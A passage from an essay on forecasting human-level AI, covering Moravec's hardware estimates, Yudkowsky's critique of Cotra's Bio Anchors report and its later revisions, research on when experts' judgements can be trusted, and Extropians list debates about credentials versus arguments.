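Yudkowsky imagines Moravec replying that evolution works blindly, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain shouldn't need long to find a way to use it. He answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have done better at matching the vision and agility of a spider.

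He also compares computing power with electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks predicting it from computing power is just as bad, and seems better only because we know how differently brains and chips use energy but not how differently they use computation. The comparison goes too far, because giving a computer more watts doesn't by itself make its programs better, whereas Moravec had decades of evidence that giving AI programs more operations did. But it is a valid objection to treating the brain's computing power as the threshold for human-level AI.

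The history of the field is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view. When Moravec was writing in 1988, programmers wrote chess programs and ran them. Neural networks more than a few layers deep didn't learn, so hardly anyone thought of using billions of times as much computation to train a system as to run it. As late as 2007, the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by training one huge model. Deep learning then made large-scale training the normal method, which added a computing requirement that Moravec's estimate had left out.

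### Did Moravec forecast AI for 2010?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec's 1988 book predicts human-level AI around 2010. Several commenters objected, including Paul Christiano, who had advised Carlsmith. Christiano called this reading uncharitable and traced it to a sentence about hardware. In that sentence, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 PC to do the same by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec's forecast for AI itself fell somewhere between those years. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, so the 1998 paper couldn't establish what he had thought in 1988.

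Moravec's 2010 date was for the supercomputer, not human-level AI. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected human-equivalent machines within forty years, by 2028. Ten years later, he told the commentators on his paper that he hoped for AI around 2020 and expected robots to perceive and move about as well as a lizard by 2010.

Moravec's writings from the 1970s would have been a better target for Yudkowsky. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimates that computers of the time were a million times less powerful than the brain, says engineers could close the gap in ten years, and suggests that machines could match humans "perhaps by the next decade".

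The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived early. Yudkowsky dates it to 2008, but Moravec recorded in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. Human-level AI did not follow, so anyone who had treated Moravec's hardware date as a date for AI would have been wrong, as Yudkowsky says. Moravec himself had not treated it that way in the book where he predicted the hardware.

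### Cotra puts a price on training

A year before Yudkowsky's essay, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the two factors he called unknown. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Then she projected how fast that requirement would fall as algorithms improved, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers' spending on it would grow.

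For the first step she used several anchors, which are biological quantities that might indicate the size of the job:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of this is about 10^24 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed by the brains of all our ancestors and their fellow animals, which Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives as 10^45 FLOP.
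- The neural network anchors assume a network about as powerful as a brain and estimate how many examples it would need to learn from.
- The genome anchor is similar, but ties the size of the network to the size of the human genome.

There are three neural network anchors because Cotra didn't know how long a system would have to act before it could learn whether it had done well. That can matter more than the brain estimate. Yudkowsky quotes the report's figures as 10^16 FLOP/s for the network and 10^13 training examples. If an example lasts one second, training takes roughly

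10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP.

If it lasts a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the total is 3 × 10^36 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 to train. Even in the case that needs less computation, a computer that can run the finished network in real time would need ten trillion seconds, or more than 300,000 years, to train it. Hall concluded in 2006 that AI was "viable now", based on a calculation that left out the computation needed for training.

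Cotra spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* summarises the combined forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he expected the builders of AGI to find a different method rather than use the methods of 2020 more efficiently. The new method might not have the quantities Cotra was estimating. He also noticed that her median was about thirty years away, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasts always put it at that distance. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy mentions that the model lets better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering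 which adjustable number made the answer come out at thirty.

### An upper bound, or no information?

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) treats the estimate as a soft upper bound, because once developers can afford to build AI by brute force, someone will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper way. New methods would then make AI arrive sooner than the model predicts, which is consistent with an upper bound. Cotra had made the same argument, but she treated her dates as a rough central estimate because she also saw reasons they might be too early, such as shortages of data and time-consuming safety tests.

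Such a bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky doubted it would, suspecting that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design would probably be enough, given decades of further invention. Karnofsky's view has held up better, since Alexander found in 2026 that progress still came mostly from more computation, and that the effects of adding it had stayed fairly predictable.

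Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast. He took it to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, and still found it impressive compared with the usual opinion at the time, that human-level AI was far off. Moravec actually gave the date as 2028, which makes this defence stronger. But a forecast can be nearly right because its errors cancel out, and Moravec had left out the computation needed for training.

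Carl Shulman, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, defended the emphasis on hardware. He treated progress in AI as the product of computing power, research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought forecasters should study computing power most closely. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments.

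Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that algorithms keep improving even when the number of researchers stays constant. She doubted that any reasonable amount of extra computation would let the old chess-style search methods match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano's figures for chess suggest that both of them had a point. Modern software would have cut the cost of the computing needed to win the 1995 computer championship about fiftyfold, and modern hardware would have cut it by far more than a thousandfold. But the old software would have been practically useless for playing at the 2015 level, whatever machine it ran on. No existing program had reached human-level AI, so the second comparison is more relevant, and it gives less support for relying on a hardware estimate alone.

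### What went wrong with the 2052 date

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a revised version of Cotra's model that let AI speed up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs against measurements from Epoch AI. According to Alexander's account of the comparison, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were fairly close, and most of the error was in algorithmic progress.

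Alexander describes the required growth in effective compute as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growing 3.6 times a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), effective compute would take about 22 years to get there, while growing 10.7 times a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) it would take about 12. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from 2042 to 2032 without any change to the anchors. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured rates.

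Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match an older program halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years because progress on a narrow benchmark might overstate progress towards transformative AI. The measured rate, a threefold gain each year, is a halving every seven or eight months, so even the 16-month figure was too slow. Yudkowsky had made fun of her estimate and said that nobody could graph algorithmic progress.

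Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one input was bad. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this. Averaging several anchors helps only if each is a sensible estimate, and more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which have little to do with how people became intelligent. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the median. The forecast date therefore holds up, but a forecaster can't count on bad estimates to err in opposite directions.

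The two also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Around 2024, developers found that models do better when they use more computation on each answer. According to the reply to Alexander, this is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, but Alexander considers it too small. Either way, Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was probably too late, but he had declined to give a median of his own, so we can't tell how close he came.

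Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had identified a more specific fault in Cotra's forecast before Crox's comparison. Cotra gave a range for the computation needed but single values for some growth rates, including that of algorithmic progress. This made her forecast look more certain than it was, and she had given less than a 10 percent chance to the part of it that includes 2030, the date Crox obtained.

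## How reliable are experts on a question like this?

Moravec, Cotra and Yudkowsky had each thought about AI for years, and they still disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive and how anyone could tell. Experience makes people better judges in some kinds of work, but in others it mostly makes them more confident.

### When experience makes a good judge

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman began with opposite opinions of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and then acted on it, with good results. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's figures showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

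In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition, though they had expected to argue. The situation has to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet them, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

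*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) explained why psychologists disagreed so much about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people such as clinical psychologists, who judge behaviour, while cognitive researchers had studied people such as physicists, whose subject is more stable. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's review found real skill in astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts do best at tasks that repeat, give feedback, break into parts and allow objective analysis.

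Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has almost none of these features. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found only one that clearly helps: people expect such forecasts to contain errors. The machine being forecast didn't exist, and most forecasters would get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also separated work that takes effort and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that takes a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture in mathematics. Someone who predicts AI from computer speed alone has to show that it needs no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

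Hardware claims differ from forecasts in that later events can't change whether they are true. Whether a 1999 PC could run a human-level AI was already settled in 1999. But people who make hardware claims get even less feedback than forecasters do. A forecast can be checked once its predicted date passes, but nobody can refute a hardware claim by showing that no suitable program exists.

A programmer may get excellent feedback every day on the programs he writes, and become very good at judging how fast a chess program will run, without having any practice at judging how fast a mind would run. Kahneman and Klein warn that skill of this kind can mislead, because most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but bad at noticing fraud.

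The speaker's confidence doesn't help much either. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so redundant and flimsy evidence tends to make them overconfident. Several estimates of the brain's computing power that are all based on the retina could easily have that effect.

### Which expert for which part

A hardware claim draws on several kinds of skill, and each covers only part of it.

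| Expert | What they can judge | How they find out they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware engineer | A machine's speed, memory and price, and roughly what the next few years will bring | Benchmarks, within months |
| Neuroscientist | How many neurons and synapses a brain has, and how often they fire | New measurements, over years |
| AI builder | How much computation a known method needs, and which methods look promising | Test runs, often within days |
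| Forecaster | How much confidence a date or probability deserves | Questions with answers due in months or a few years |

None of these experts can say how little computation would be enough for human-level intelligence. Much of the disagreement between estimates of the brain's computing power comes from how many operations they count for each nerve signal, and no single profession has the knowledge to settle that number either. A neuroscientist can measure the signal, but only someone who had written a program to do the signal's job would know which details the program could leave out.

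McCarthy had about fifty years' experience of AI research, so he was a good judge when he said that the field lacked important ideas. He was much less qualified to judge whether the computers of 1977 were fast enough, because he had never seen a human-level program run on any computer. Moravec knew from his own work how many instructions a program needs to find an edge, but he relied on other people for the size and structure of the retina. A good forecaster might know none of this and still notice, as Hobbhahn did with Cotra's model, that a forecast uses single values for quantities nobody knows exactly.

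### Specialists compared with other people

The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The experts typically had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience. According to Collins, they barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33 percent chance. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but the more experienced experts did no better than the less experienced ones.

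Kahneman and Klein report that Tetlock's experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They think this is because small accidents can change history too much for anyone to predict it. The date of human-level AI is hard to predict partly for the same reason, since it depends on budgets and on what governments and companies decide. The amount of computing power that AI needs doesn't depend on politics, so Tetlock's results are weaker evidence about how well experts can estimate it.

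Armstrong and Sotala compared expert and non-expert predictions about AI. They took the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI from a database of 257, and reduced each to a single year. They counted 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-expert predictions (39 percent). They concluded that nothing distinguished the expert predictions from the non-expert ones, or from 15 earlier predictions that had already failed.

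People still quote this result, but it comes from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column recording the basis for each prediction, where "expert authority" seems to have meant that the predictor relied on expert intuition without giving reasons. Kurzweil and Moravec therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake.

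Grace published figures, including an analysis by Armstrong, for the groups people actually belonged to. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median predicted dates.

| Group | Median date in predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27 percent | 23 percent |
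| Futurists | 2031 | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13 percent | 50 percent |

The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ. People who work on AGI may know something that others don't, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. That second effect would make the field too optimistic as a whole even if joining it changed nobody's judgement. Optimistic predictions are also more likely to get published, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*. Someone who reads many confident forecasts by AGI researchers, as subscribers to the Extropians list did, should allow for both effects.

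### What AI researchers expect

Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking researchers who would not have published a prediction. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy discusses a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973. Almost all the computer scientists surveyed expected human-level machines to be more than twenty years away, which doesn't fit the field's reputation for wild optimism.

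Muehlhauser thought only one survey up to 2016 had a properly chosen sample of AI scientists. In it, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. The respondents disagreed widely, and the dates they gave for a 50 percent chance had a standard deviation of 110 years.

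These dates were close to the ones people got by extrapolating hardware trends to the level of the brain. Muehlhauser suspected that many of the scientists already knew Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations and that these had influenced their answers. If so, anyone who treats the survey as separate evidence from the hardware estimates is partly counting the same extrapolations twice.

In the largest survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got answers in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents' combined forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

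The wording of the question changed the answer much more than the extra year did. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date. The two answers are inconsistent, because doing a job is itself a task, so machines that are better at every task could do every job. Quoting 2116 as the opinion of AI researchers would be just as accurate as quoting 2047. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), cautions that the respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting its progress.

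Even professional forecasting groups have trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would later judge the pace of progress. The institute had to correct its account of the answers, because predicting other people's verdicts isn't the same as estimating how likely each pace is. The discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

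### Specialists and proven forecasters

If forecasting is a separate skill, people who are good at it might do better than AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this with a tournament it ran between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well on them overall.

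On AI, both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists three tests on which language models scored much higher than the forecasters had expected. They are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the superforecasters had given the AI results that happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent among specialists. So knowing the subject helped, although the specialists were surprised too.

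Superforecasters' longer-range predictions about AI are hard to rely on. In a follow-up survey reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. They had earned their reputation by forecasting current events, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that this skill may not carry over to something new and decades away. AI company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, but their wish to attract investors may bias their predictions. The 80,000 Hours review estimates that in January 2025 they gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2026.

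Most experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected much slower progress than the company leaders did. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

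The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI, but Voss and Goertzel overestimated it, so correcting every expert's forecast in the same direction would be a mistake.

Individual forecasters have been bringing their dates forward. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved one of his median dates from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That date is for when an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of people's dates for AGI. Everyone on it who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier, whereas nearly all the changes in 2025 were to later dates. The forecasters are probably reacting to the same news and to one another, so if ten of them change their dates in the same month,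 that is much weaker evidence than ten independent changes would be.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, ratings from people qualified to judge their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

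Laypeople can check some parts of an expert's argument but not others. Anyone can redo the multiplication Moravec used to scale up from the retina to the whole brain, but few people can judge whether the retina is typical nerve tissue. Goldman suggests that laypeople can also watch how each side handles objections. When Sandberg objected to scaling by volume, Moravec gave a reason for it. When Hanson asked how the number of trials needed to develop AI depends on the number of researchers, Moravec had no figures. A reader who knew no neuroscience could notice the difference. How well someone answers objections is only a rough guide, though, since some people do it well because they are good debaters.

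**Agreement.** Suppose expert X endorses a claim, and then expert Y does too. Goldman shows that the odds in favour of the claim should then change by a factor of

If expert X endorses a claim and expert Y then agrees, the combined strength of their evidence for the claim equals (chance that X endorses it if it is true ÷ chance that X endorses it if it is false) × (chance that Y then agrees if it is true ÷ chance that Y then agrees if it is false).

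Suppose you give the claim a 25 percent chance of being true, and expert X is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement raises the chance to 50 percent. If expert Y is just as good a judge and worked independently, Y's agreement raises it to 75 percent. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would agree whether or not the claim is true, so the chance stays at 50 percent. It also stays at 50 percent if Y agrees with X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

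Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's rule against counting dependent opinions doesn't always hold. For example, if you know little about an expert, and someone who is good at choosing whom to trust decides to follow her, that decision tells you something about her. Still, McCarthy and Minsky had helped to found the same field and had known each other's work for half a century. Their agreement that computers were fast enough is weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached separately by a chip designer and a neuroscientist would be.

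**Ratings by other experts**, including degrees and professional posts, show that established people in a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. But no field had a tested method for working out how much computing power human-level AI needs, so nobody was qualified to judge who was good at it. A high reputation in AI is better evidence that someone knows which programs work, because other researchers can check by running the programs.

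To show how much financial interests can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent among those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies fund studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, a favourable conclusion is weaker evidence if the study would probably have reached it regardless of the drug's merits.

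Voss was in a similar position, because he ran a company built on his claim that existing hardware was adequate. Investors would have had little reason to fund a design that had to wait twenty years for faster computers. He may well have founded the company because he already believed the claim, but a listener should expect to hear it from him whether or not it was true. His admission that reaching human level would take "very substantial resources" deserves more weight than his opening claim, because it could only make the company harder to sell.

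Whole fields can also be biased, which is much harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers who compete for grants may habitually overstate how much their evidence proves, and outsiders then can't rely on their colleagues' agreement as a check.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of an expert's reliability, because a question that only experts can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. For example, it takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens.

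People were already judging the AGI entrepreneurs in this way by 2007. That year an anonymous commenter on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of futurists, agreed with him that Voss and Goertzel had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". The commenter thought Kurzweil had predicted technology quite well, except for how quickly consumers would adopt it. Someone reading Voss's paper in 2002 had much less evidence. His company's early investors had already put their money in by the time the dates it had given, 2009 to 2012, passed without human-level AI.

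An expert's track record also has to be in the relevant skill. Moravec's 1988 forecast about supercomputers came true early, which is good evidence that he understood hardware trends. His hopes in the 1970s for human-level machines were much too optimistic. Neither result is much evidence for or against his estimate of how many operations a brain needs, because engineers can build a fast computer on schedule without learning how much computation a mind requires.

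## If you can check the argument yourself, do credentials still matter?

A listener who can't tell which experts to trust might try to judge the argument and ignore who made it. Members of the Extropians list disagreed about this twice in 2000. In March they argued about Yudkowsky, who had written a design for an AI but had no formal qualifications in the field. In September they argued about Franklin Wayne Poley, who had co-written a psychology textbook and thought a human-level machine might already exist.

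### No code and no endorsements

Robert Bradbury started the first dispute with a passing remark. He treated human-equivalent hardware as the easier part, and wrote that whether good AI then took 5 years or 20 depended on Yudkowsky, "Doug" and a few others. Doug was presumably Douglas Lenat, who was building Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick objected to the compliment. In *AI done here cheap* (2000), he wrote that he would rather see working code or investors offering money, and that Yudkowsky had so far only talked "a good game". He added that Robin Hanson, whom he called the only formal AI expert on the list, had misgivings about the design. Neither Moravec nor Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, had rushed to adopt Yudkowsky's ideas, though both knew about his website.

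That last point is hardly information about the design, though it sounds like the verdict of two experts and Bradbury called it "interesting information". People who haven't read a design won't adopt it, however good or bad it is. Yudkowsky asked whether Moravec had made any comments or, like Vinge, had only heard of the site without reading anything on it, which wouldn't tell anyone much. Broderick explained that both men owned his book *The Spike*, which gives Yudkowsky's web addresses. Vinge had told him that he hadn't looked at the pages yet, and Broderick couldn't recall any comment from Moravec.

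Hanson's misgivings were better evidence. He had been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson*, and he objected specifically to Yudkowsky's broad-brush approach and unorthodox algorithms. His experience helped him judge whether the design resembled anything that had worked before. It would have helped much less in estimating how much computing power a human-level AI needs, but Broderick had questioned only the part of Bradbury's remark about software.

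As for the missing code, Yudkowsky replied that Drexler had taken 12 years to get from his first paper on nanotechnology to a full technical book. Yudkowsky had worked for a year and a half without funding, so, he argued, nobody should expect him to have got further, even if he were everything he said he was. The missing code indeed doesn't help to tell a genius from a crank, since neither would have had any by March 2000 without funding. But the reply leaves listeners with whatever opinion they had before, and most people who set out to build a human-level AI don't succeed.

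Yudkowsky concluded that people would have to read his design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and "judge for yourself the mind that wrote it". Broderick couldn't do that. He had signed his first message as the worst programmer in the known universe, and he later repeated that he was incompetent to judge anyone's code or project design. Yudkowsky also wrote that the people he was interested in could generally see that the design was worth trying. If he was choosing his judges partly by whether they liked the design, their approval is very weak evidence that it was good.

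Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software, asked whether anyone who had tried to build AI systems had evaluated the ideas, and recommended presenting them at an AI conference. In cryptography, he wrote, thousands of people invent ciphers and can't get an expert to look at them, but when a cipher appears at a conference the top names are "on it like sharks". This kind of test would help readers like Broderick, because an outsider can understand that a cipher has survived such an attack without following the mathematics. The test would be less decisive for an AI design, because critics can break a bad cipher but can usually only say that a bad design looks unpromising.

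A week later Aaron Davidson, a list member who was starting a master's degree in AI and had studied the design, said he had found plenty of problems. Much of it was so high-level that he compared it to making a whole enchilada before anyone knows how to refry beans, and he expected nearly all the plans to need rewriting. He was still impressed, and had not seen a better or more organised plan for the same goal. Even the best available plan, though, may have very little chance of working. Davidson's credential was slight, but he had read the work, so his opinion is worth more than the silence of two famous men who apparently hadn't. He also called himself a Singularitarian, a supporter of Yudkowsky's cause, so his criticisms are stronger evidence than his praise.

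Yudkowsky later wrote, in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), that he had become "way too impressed with myself" by comparing himself with other people who said they would build AGI. At one of the first AGI conferences, he had met the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power. Over lunch, Yudkowsky learned that he was a creationist. Yudkowsky realised that nobody had to pass any test before starting an AGI project. He was also sure that a creationist couldn't understand thinking well enough to build AGI. One lunch conversation isn't enough evidence for that, but he was right that leading an AGI project is a poor credential.

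### Hal-2001

Poley began with a comparison to the American moon programme as it looked in 1960. He thought enough was already publicly known to start a project to surpass human intelligence, and that it would succeed if someone put in ten years and tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He had put the idea to Minsky and the robotics pioneer Joseph Engelberger, and said they couldn't talk him out of it.

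Finney replied that only "a small but vocal minority" expected AI so fast. He suspected more people would agree with Moravec's range of 2030 to 2040, or possibly the 2020s. His reply is reasonable evidence of opinion on the list but weaker evidence about AI, since the members who agreed with Moravec had probably read him. The following week, in another discussion, Finney gave three reasons why superhuman AI could take more than 20 years: progress in chips might level off, software had been improving slowly, and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. A reader can look into each of these separately.

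Poley answered, "How about 2001, Hal?" and named his machine Hal-2001. His argument came from *Individual Differences*, the textbook he had written with Al Buss in 1976, which describes 19 primary mental abilities. Psychologists can combine people's test scores on abilities such as arithmetic, reasoning, memory and verbal skill into a good estimate of general intelligence. Poley reasoned that a machine that beat people on all 19 would have surpassed human intelligence. His $5 calculator already excelled at arithmetic, and computers were ahead in memory and spelling. He listed four areas that might still need inventions: recognising speech in noise, recognising objects in clutter, holding a conversation, and reading well enough to answer questions. Since there had been progress in all four, he saw no reason why such a machine couldn't be built now.

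Poley's credential covered what these tests measure in people. A few tests can indicate a person's general intelligence because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who is good at arithmetic is usually better than average at other things too. This isn't true of a calculator, so its skill at arithmetic is no evidence that it could learn a trade. The textbook also didn't qualify Poley to judge how hard it is to program a computer to hold a conversation, and the four areas he set aside contained a large part of the problem. His only argument that Hal-2001 might already exist in secret was that no first-rate military could ignore the opportunity, which is a reason to expect that a military would try to build it, but not that it would succeed.

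Samantha Atkins, another list member, told Poley that many people, including many leading experts, were "pretty darn sure" that human-level thinking needs something much closer to human-level computing power. She asked him to show why they were wrong, which was a fair request to someone proposing a date one year away. But she didn't name any of the experts or give their reasons, and Minsky, whom Poley had just been corresponding with, thought existing hardware was adequate. She could have cited Moravec's estimate that even the best supercomputers of 1998 fell well short of a brain. She did better on software, where she gave her own reason, that nobody had a satisfactory general learning program or a good model of how people build abstract concepts from what they perceive.

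Poley replied that he cared about a mind's results, not how it reached them. He thought "some estimates have been made" of the hardware a conversational program would need, and that present technology could meet the requirement. He gave no figure or source, so on this point he had neither an argument nor an expert. He also asked Atkins which of the 19 abilities would cause trouble and what invention it needed. This question was his best contribution, because a specific answer would have given them something to investigate.

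He also quoted a dictum he attributed to the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, "If it can be verbalized it can be programmed". Atkins told him to read the literature, and wrote that she had nothing to say to anyone "so backwards" as to quote Skinner. She was rejecting the sentence because of its author, though it could be true whoever said it. She could have replied instead that the dictum helps only with abilities people can put into words. Moravec thought most human intuition was unconscious, and nobody can state the rules they use to recognise a friend's face.

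In his final message, Poley appealed to authorities too. He mentioned Kurzweil's forecast that the century would bring 20,000 years' worth of progress, and Lenat's web page on how to build HAL in three easy steps.

### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

In 2007 Yudkowsky worked out a general version of what he had told Broderick, which was that argument screens off authority. One piece of evidence screens off another when, once you know the first, the second adds nothing. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints make no further difference:

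P(guilty, given presence and fingerprints) = P(guilty, given presence).

Yudkowsky thought an expert's opinion was indirect evidence for a claim. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who encounter those arguments tend to accept it. If you know only that an expert believes something, you can infer that good arguments for it probably exist. If you have followed the arguments yourself, you no longer need the expert's opinion as evidence that they exist.

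If a geologist gives you only his opinion about a rock, you would still want to know his reasons, but once you have followed all of them, his job title adds little. Yudkowsky imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent making equally good technical cases, with references that check out. The geologist has at most a small advantage.

Yudkowsky still gave authorities a small advantage, because a good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he had also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and in his words, "algebra trumps authority". Readers of hardware estimates can check for mistakes too. They can see that Sandberg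 corrected Moravec's figure in the wrong direction without a degree in neuroscience.

Hanson replied that experts rarely present a full technical case to people who can follow it, and do so in only a few technical fields. Even when they seem to, the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them. If he is right, an expert's belief usually reflects some information that isn't in the published argument, so credentials still matter somewhat.

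### Combining an argument with credentials

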